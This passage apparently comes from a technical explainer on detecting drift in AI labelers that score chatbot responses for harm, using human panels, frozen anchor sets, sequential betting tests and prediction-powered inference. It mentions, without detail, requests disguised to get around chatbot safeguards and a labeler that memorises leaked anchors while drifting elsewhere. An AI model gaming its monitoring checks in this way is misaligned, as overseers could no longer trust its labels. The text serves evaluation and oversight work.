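|---|---|---|
| Two fresh panels of 20 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| The same, with demographic quotas | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Half of the raters return, raw averages | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Half return, only their own change counts | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| All 20 return | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Fresh panels of 20, half of the ratings on 50 shared responses | 7.1 | 7.1 |
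| Two fresh panels of 100, 20 responses each | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| One panel of 20 rates both generations' responses, mixed | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The mixed panel does best because it needs no assumption about how people change between rounds. But each member has to rate 200 responses instead of 100, and the figure assumes that each member is equally strict with both generations.

These figures leave out chance differences between the two sets of responses, which no choice of raters can remove. Suppose each generation supplies 400 new responses with five ratings each, and the gap between AI label and human opinion has the SD of 0.35 assumed earlier. The mixed panel's noise floor then rises from 3.5 points to 7.8, while the fresh panels' floor rises only from 13.7 to 15.4. Once the mixed panel has removed the effect of rater severity, the choice of responses is the larger source of noise. The developer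 can lower the mixed panel's floor to 4.7 points by using 2,000 responses per generation with one rating each.

Riley and colleagues found the same thing for translations. On a fixed budget, rating each of many documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The drawback for harm ratings is that a single rating per response can't show which responses raters disagree about.

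Even the mixed panel can't detect a drift of one point in a single generation. That would take about 25,000 ratings per generation, ignoring differences between the sets of responses.

### If the public has changed its mind

The main objection to these designs is that severity may be what the developer ought to measure. Suppose that between two checks people become less tolerant of jokes about disability, and a new panel calls 5 points more of the shared responses harmful. A severity correction attributes those 5 points to the makeup of the panel and subtracts them. The AI labels then appear to match human opinion as well as before, even though they now match it less well. Rating old and new responses together has a similar effect, because the panel applies today's standard to both.

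Some corrections for rater differences also remove real differences between the responses. Riley and colleagues weakly recommend rescaling each rater's scores to have the same mean and spread, which is reasonable when every rater sees every system. But if a new panel sees only the new generation's responses, rescaling makes its average equal the old panel's, even if the new responses are much less harmful.

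Comparisons with and without a correction for rater severity answer different questions. The corrected comparison shows whether the labeler has moved relative to a fixed standard, while the uncorrected one shows whether the labels still match what people think now. The uncorrected comparison needs large, carefully sampled panels because it keeps all the noise from differences in severity. The developer can run the corrected comparison at every generation and the more expensive uncorrected one perhaps once a year, and publish both results.

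The ratings contain some evidence about which explanation is right. A change in public opinion is likely to affect some subjects more than others. If the new panel is stricter only about disability, a model that gives each rater a single severity value can't account for the change and will fit those responses badly. If returning raters have also become stricter by the same 5 points, recruitment can't be the cause.

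A shift shared by all raters is harder to interpret. *Reliability of AI Agents* acknowledges that if both of its reviewers had changed their standards together, the result would have looked like a change in the agent. Rating the old responses again would reveal such a shift, but the developer still wouldn't know whether it reflected a change in public opinion or the effect on raters of reading too many chatbot answers.

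## Frozen human labels as a fixed reference

All the designs so far need new human ratings at every check. A developer can instead collect the ratings once, as an anchor set, which is a fixed group of items whose human labels never change. Each new AI labeler then scores the same items, so a check costs only as much as running the model.

The original panel may have been unusually strict or lenient, but its error is the same at every check. Suppose a panel of 20 calls 30% of 1,000 anchors harmful, while people in general would call 33% of them harmful:

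| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors the AI labels harmful | 33% | 31% | 29% |
| Gap from the frozen panel | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| Gap from people in general | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The frozen labels correctly show a fall of two points per generation, but they get the level wrong and make the second labeler look closer to human opinion than the first. With the severity SD of 0.15 used earlier, a panel of 20 raters is typically off by 3.4 points and a panel of 100 by 1.5. Because the developer pays for this panel only once, a large one is easier to justify.

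The AI labels alone are enough to measure the size of a change, but the human labels are needed to tell whether the change moved towards or away from the panel's opinion.

A few anchors are enough to detect a large change. Sunkavalli tested five version changes in AI essay graders, and all five shifted severity, by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would reliably detect four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest would take about 100 essays.

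### Monitoring between generations

A labeler can also change without the developer's knowledge, because many companies rent one from a provider that may replace the model without notice. If the share of responses labeled harmful then rises, either the chatbot has become worse or the labeler has become stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses an anchor set to tell these apart.

At regular intervals, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor. If its score is y and the human label is h, both between 0 and 1, the gap statistic is

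g = (y − h + 1) / 2

It equals 0.5 when the two match and is higher when the judge's score is higher. The average gap over all anchors at the start is the baseline.

An ordinary 5% significance test doesn't suit constant monitoring, because every repetition is another chance of a false alarm. Li uses a betting test instead. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1, and each re-scored anchor multiplies the stake by

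1 + λ(baseline − g)

Here λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. This version is a bet that the judge's scores have fallen, and a second version is a bet that they have risen.

If a labeler gives yes/no harm labels and makes equally many errors in each direction, the baseline is 0.5. With λ = 1, the stake grows by half when the labeler says "harmless" and the panel said "harmful", halves in the opposite case, and stays the same when they agree. If the labeler hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 40 is then at most 1 in 40, however long the monitoring lasts and however often anyone checks. With two stakes, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

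Li tested the method on ratings of chatbot answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and on ratings of summaries. Neither task involved harmlessness. Each simulated run had 1,200 items, with a change after item 300. One of 200 anchors was re-scored after every fifth item. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, average scores on most qualities rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale. The test detected this in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. In another table, Li gives the detection rate for chatbot answers as 97%, presumably because two of the alarms came before the change.

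In the runs on chatbot answers, the alarm typically came about 500 items, or 100 re-scored anchors, after the change. With only 50 anchors and one re-scored every 20 items, the test detected the change in 4 of 60 runs.

Li also ran the usual alternative, a significance test on a rolling window of recent results, repeated after every new anchor score. When nothing had changed, it gave false alarms in 75% of the runs on chatbot answers and 67% of the runs on summaries. The betting test gave false alarms in 3%.

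To decide what has changed, Li compares this alarm with one from the main monitor, which watches for falling scores on new items. A worse chatbot can't affect the anchors. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of items after the main one, Li attributes the change to the judge. If only the main alarm sounds, or the anchor alarm comes later than that, Li attributes the change to the system.

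The waiting period matters because a stricter judge can set off the main alarm before enough anchors have been re-scored. In one experiment, Li told the judge to choose the lower score when in doubt. The rule wrongly attributed the alarm to the system in 29 of 120 runs on chatbot answers with a wait of 50 items, and in 10 with a wait of 300.

The rule's main monitor checks only for worsening scores, so a labeler that becomes more lenient makes the chatbot look safer and does not trigger the main alarm. Only the anchors can reveal this change. The rule also attributes the change to the labeler when both the labeler and the chatbot have changed, as would normally happen in a training loop that replaces them together.

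The betting test is also slow to detect small changes. Suppose the yes/no labeler disagrees with the panel on 10% of anchors, half in each direction. If it then loosens by six points, the stake reaches 40 after roughly 200 re-scored anchors, but a loosening of one point takes more than 7,000, even with the best choice of λ. When the developer knows a new labeler is coming, running both versions on every anchor is far more efficient.

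### Why the average is not enough

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three AI judges on a frozen pool of 348 machine-learning research proposals. They set aside 48 proposals as anchors, including 12 with known flaws and 12 without. The table gives the changes in standard deviations of the scores:

| Judge | Change on anchors | Change on wider pool | Top 30% of proposals replaced |
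|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

The evidence that Gemma became stricter is only suggestive. The result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the change on the wider pool could be due to chance.

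Zhang and Yang distinguish three failures, which correspond to the three forms of drift in harmlessness labels. In their model, a judge weighs several criteria, adds a constant and converts the result into a score. If the constant changes, every score moves in the same direction, which they call a change of origin. If the weights change, some items swap places in the ranking, which is a change of order. If the conversion flattens, different items get nearly the same score, which is a loss of resolution.

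The average reveals a change of origin but can miss the other two kinds of change. Qwen's change was mostly one of origin. The new Gemma was 0.80 SD stricter than the old one on the weakest third of proposals but 0.43 SD more lenient on the strongest third, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average. The new Mistral gave the same score to 93% of the wider pool, but its average suggests only that it became more lenient. Its final scores no longer distinguished the flawed anchors from the sound ones, although it still wrote a specific justification for each proposal and listed more defects in the flawed anchors.

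Mistral collapsed on the proposals but not on a set of 48 code reviews, and rewording the prompt partly reversed the collapse. A labeler that works well on hate speech could therefore fail on medical advice.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on about 50 anchors, using around 200 calls to the model. If scores have bunched together, the developer should not use the judge. If the ranking has changed more than it does when the same version runs twice, the developer should re-score everything or keep the old judge. If only the origin has moved, a correction is enough.

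The check for bunching needs adapting to harmlessness because one of its triggers, more than half of the scores falling on a single value, is normal for yes/no labels when most responses are harmless. A developer should apply the check to the labeler's probabilities instead, or measure how well the labeler separates anchors that nearly everyone calls harmful from those that nearly everyone calls harmless.

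Even correcting for origin has limited benefits. In Sunkavalli's data, calibrating each version on 100 anchors almost completely removed a spurious drop of 133 points. But for one very strict grader, calibration only reduced the share of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark from 57% to 26%.

### Labels that change without a new labeler

AI labelers don't always repeat their own labels. In *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), 11 models judged which of two responses was safer. The researchers used temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness. When they repeated the run, up to 5.7% of a model's verdicts changed, partly because servers group requests differently each time. Overall win rates moved by at most 0.6 percentage points.

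Average scores are similarly stable in other tests. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning an unchanged judge on a test of general chatbot quality changed 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts but moved the total by only about one point. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that accept images, three runs of the same judge gave nearly identical average scores.

This variation limits what anchors can detect, but much less than differences between people do. If 2% of labels change between two runs of the same labeler, about 20 labels change on 1,000 anchors. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel, so the total typically moves by four or five. The smallest change the developer can reliably detect is then about 1.3 percentage points, or 0.6 with 5,000 anchors. With two fresh panels of 20 people, it is more than 13.

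The labeler's instructions also have to stay fixed. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave LLM judges a safety policy and reworded versions that three annotators confirmed had the same meaning. Rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the normal variation between runs. Moving the exceptions to the start of the policy had the largest effect in three of four judges. A developer who rewords the policy while replacing the model can't tell which change affected the labels.

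If the chatbot also writes new responses for each check, its randomness adds to the noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured this by comparing two sets of answers from an unchanged model, where the true difference is zero. Most of the noise came from the model's answers rather than the AI judge. A frozen set of responses avoids this source of noise but can't show how the labeler treats new responses.

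### What old anchors can miss

The anchors may not resemble the items the labeler handles now. For Gemma, Zhang and Yang measured a larger change on the anchors than on the wider pool. When they later compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 as judges, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter on the anchors but 0.73 SD stricter on the pool.

Judges that do well on a standard test set can do badly on other material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety judges on responses that four chatbots gave to harmful requests, many of them disguised to get around the chatbots' safeguards. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses, the judges often did little better than chance. For undisguised requests, one judge correctly classified 45% of one chatbot's responses and 58% of another's. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were often wrong.

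These figures overstate the problem for ordinary traffic, because the researchers collected human labels only for responses that another AI judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most plain refusals. But the study shows that a labeler's accuracy depends on which chatbot wrote the response, and a training loop repeatedly replaces the chatbot.

Even a harmless change in style can affect a labeler's judgments. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant showed judges two copies of the same response, one with an apology added at the start. GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic copy safer. If newer chatbots apologise less, an unchanged labeler may judge them more harshly. Its labels on the anchors would stay the same, while its labels on current responses would move further from human opinion.

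A labeler can also drift on only one subject. Li's test pools all topics, so it is less sensitive to such drift. Reporting each type of harm separately helps but requires more anchors. Financial advice and other regulated subjects deserve particular attention because Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that AI judges were poor at spotting safety problems there and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence.

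Anchors can leak into training data, and a labeler that has learned the anchor labels will keep matching them while it drifts on everything else. Zhang and Yang found that the new Qwen recognised 29% of the proposals, compared with 12% for the old one, and that the two versions' scores differed slightly more on recognised proposals. They call this their weakest finding, because the recognised proposals also differed in age and quality. A developer can keep some anchors out of all training data and use them rarely. If the labeler matches the regular anchors much better than these reserved ones, it was probably trained on the regular ones.

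Finally, the human labels become outdated. If public opinion changes, a labeler that follows it will appear to drift. Li recommends relabeling the anchors periodically. The new panel will have its own severity, but the developer can avoid mistaking a difference between panels for drift by running the current labeler on both the old and new anchor sets. If the share of harmful labels fell by three points on the old set before the switch and falls by two points on the new set afterwards, the total change is five points. That sum doesn't depend on either panel's severity, but it does assume that the two sets contain similar items.

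### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

To learn how the labeler treats current responses, the developer needs human labels for some of them. *Prediction-powered inference* reduces the number required. The method, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) describe in a paper of the same name, uses a small human-labeled sample to correct a large number of AI labels:

corrected share = AI share on all responses − (AI share − human share on the sample)

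Suppose an AI labeler marks 26% of 10,000 responses as harmful. On a random sample of 400, it marks 27% and people mark 31%, so adding the 4-point difference to 26% gives a corrected share of 30%. If the labeler and the human label differ on 10% of the sample, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3.2 points. The 400 human labels alone would give an interval of ±4.5 points.

The correction can make the result less precise if the AI labels are poor. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by giving the AI labels less weight when they predict the human labels badly.

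The savings depend on the correlation ρ between the AI and human labels. With the best weighting and an unlimited supply of AI labels, each human label does the work of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

human labels. In the example, ρ² is about 0.58, so 400 labels are worth about 950. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the factor can't exceed two when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In a safety test, the model's accuracy is its share of safe responses. If 95% of a chatbot's responses are safe and the labeler agrees with people 95% of the time, the factor is at most about 1.9. The method therefore saves least on chatbots that are already fairly safe.

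Dorner and colleagues also show that high agreement with people places only a loose limit on a labeler's bias. Suppose people call 30% of responses harmful. One labeler calls 35% harmful and errs only by flagging too many, while its successor calls 25% harmful and errs only by flagging too few. Both agree with people 95% of the time, although the share of harmful labels has fallen by ten percentage points.

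The correction must be re-estimated for each generation. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is more fragile than evaluating one, because a correction may not work equally well for both. The basic method also requires the human-labeled responses to come from the same source as the rest, which rules out an old anchor set.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't adjust for rater severity, because it treats the human labels as correct. If 20 people supply the 400 labels, the interval of ±3.2 points doesn't include their typical severity error of 3.4 points, and more AI labels won't reduce that error.

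### Using anchors and fresh panels together

Anchors are human labels frozen as a fixed standard, whereas fresh panels give current opinion about current responses. Anchors are far more sensitive to slow drift, so it makes sense to test every new labeler against them before it produces any training data. The developer can run the old and new labelers twice each, compare their strictness, ranking and spread of scores for each type of harm, and check whether the labels that changed moved away from the human ones.

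A large fresh panel can then rate a random sample of current responses at longer intervals. If it also rates some of the anchors, the developer can investigate cases in which the two methods disagree:

| Labels on anchors | Gap from fresh panels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No sign of drift, though small or local drift remains possible |
| Changed | Unchanged | Drift below the panels' noise floor, or people's opinions moved the same way |
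| Unchanged | Changed | A different mix of raters, a change in opinion, or responses the labeler handles badly |
| Changed | Changed | Drift, if both changes go in the same direction |

In the third case, the new panel's ratings of the anchors narrow down the cause. If they match the original panel's ratings, the new responses are the likely problem. If they differ, either opinion has changed or the new panel happens to be stricter or more lenient.
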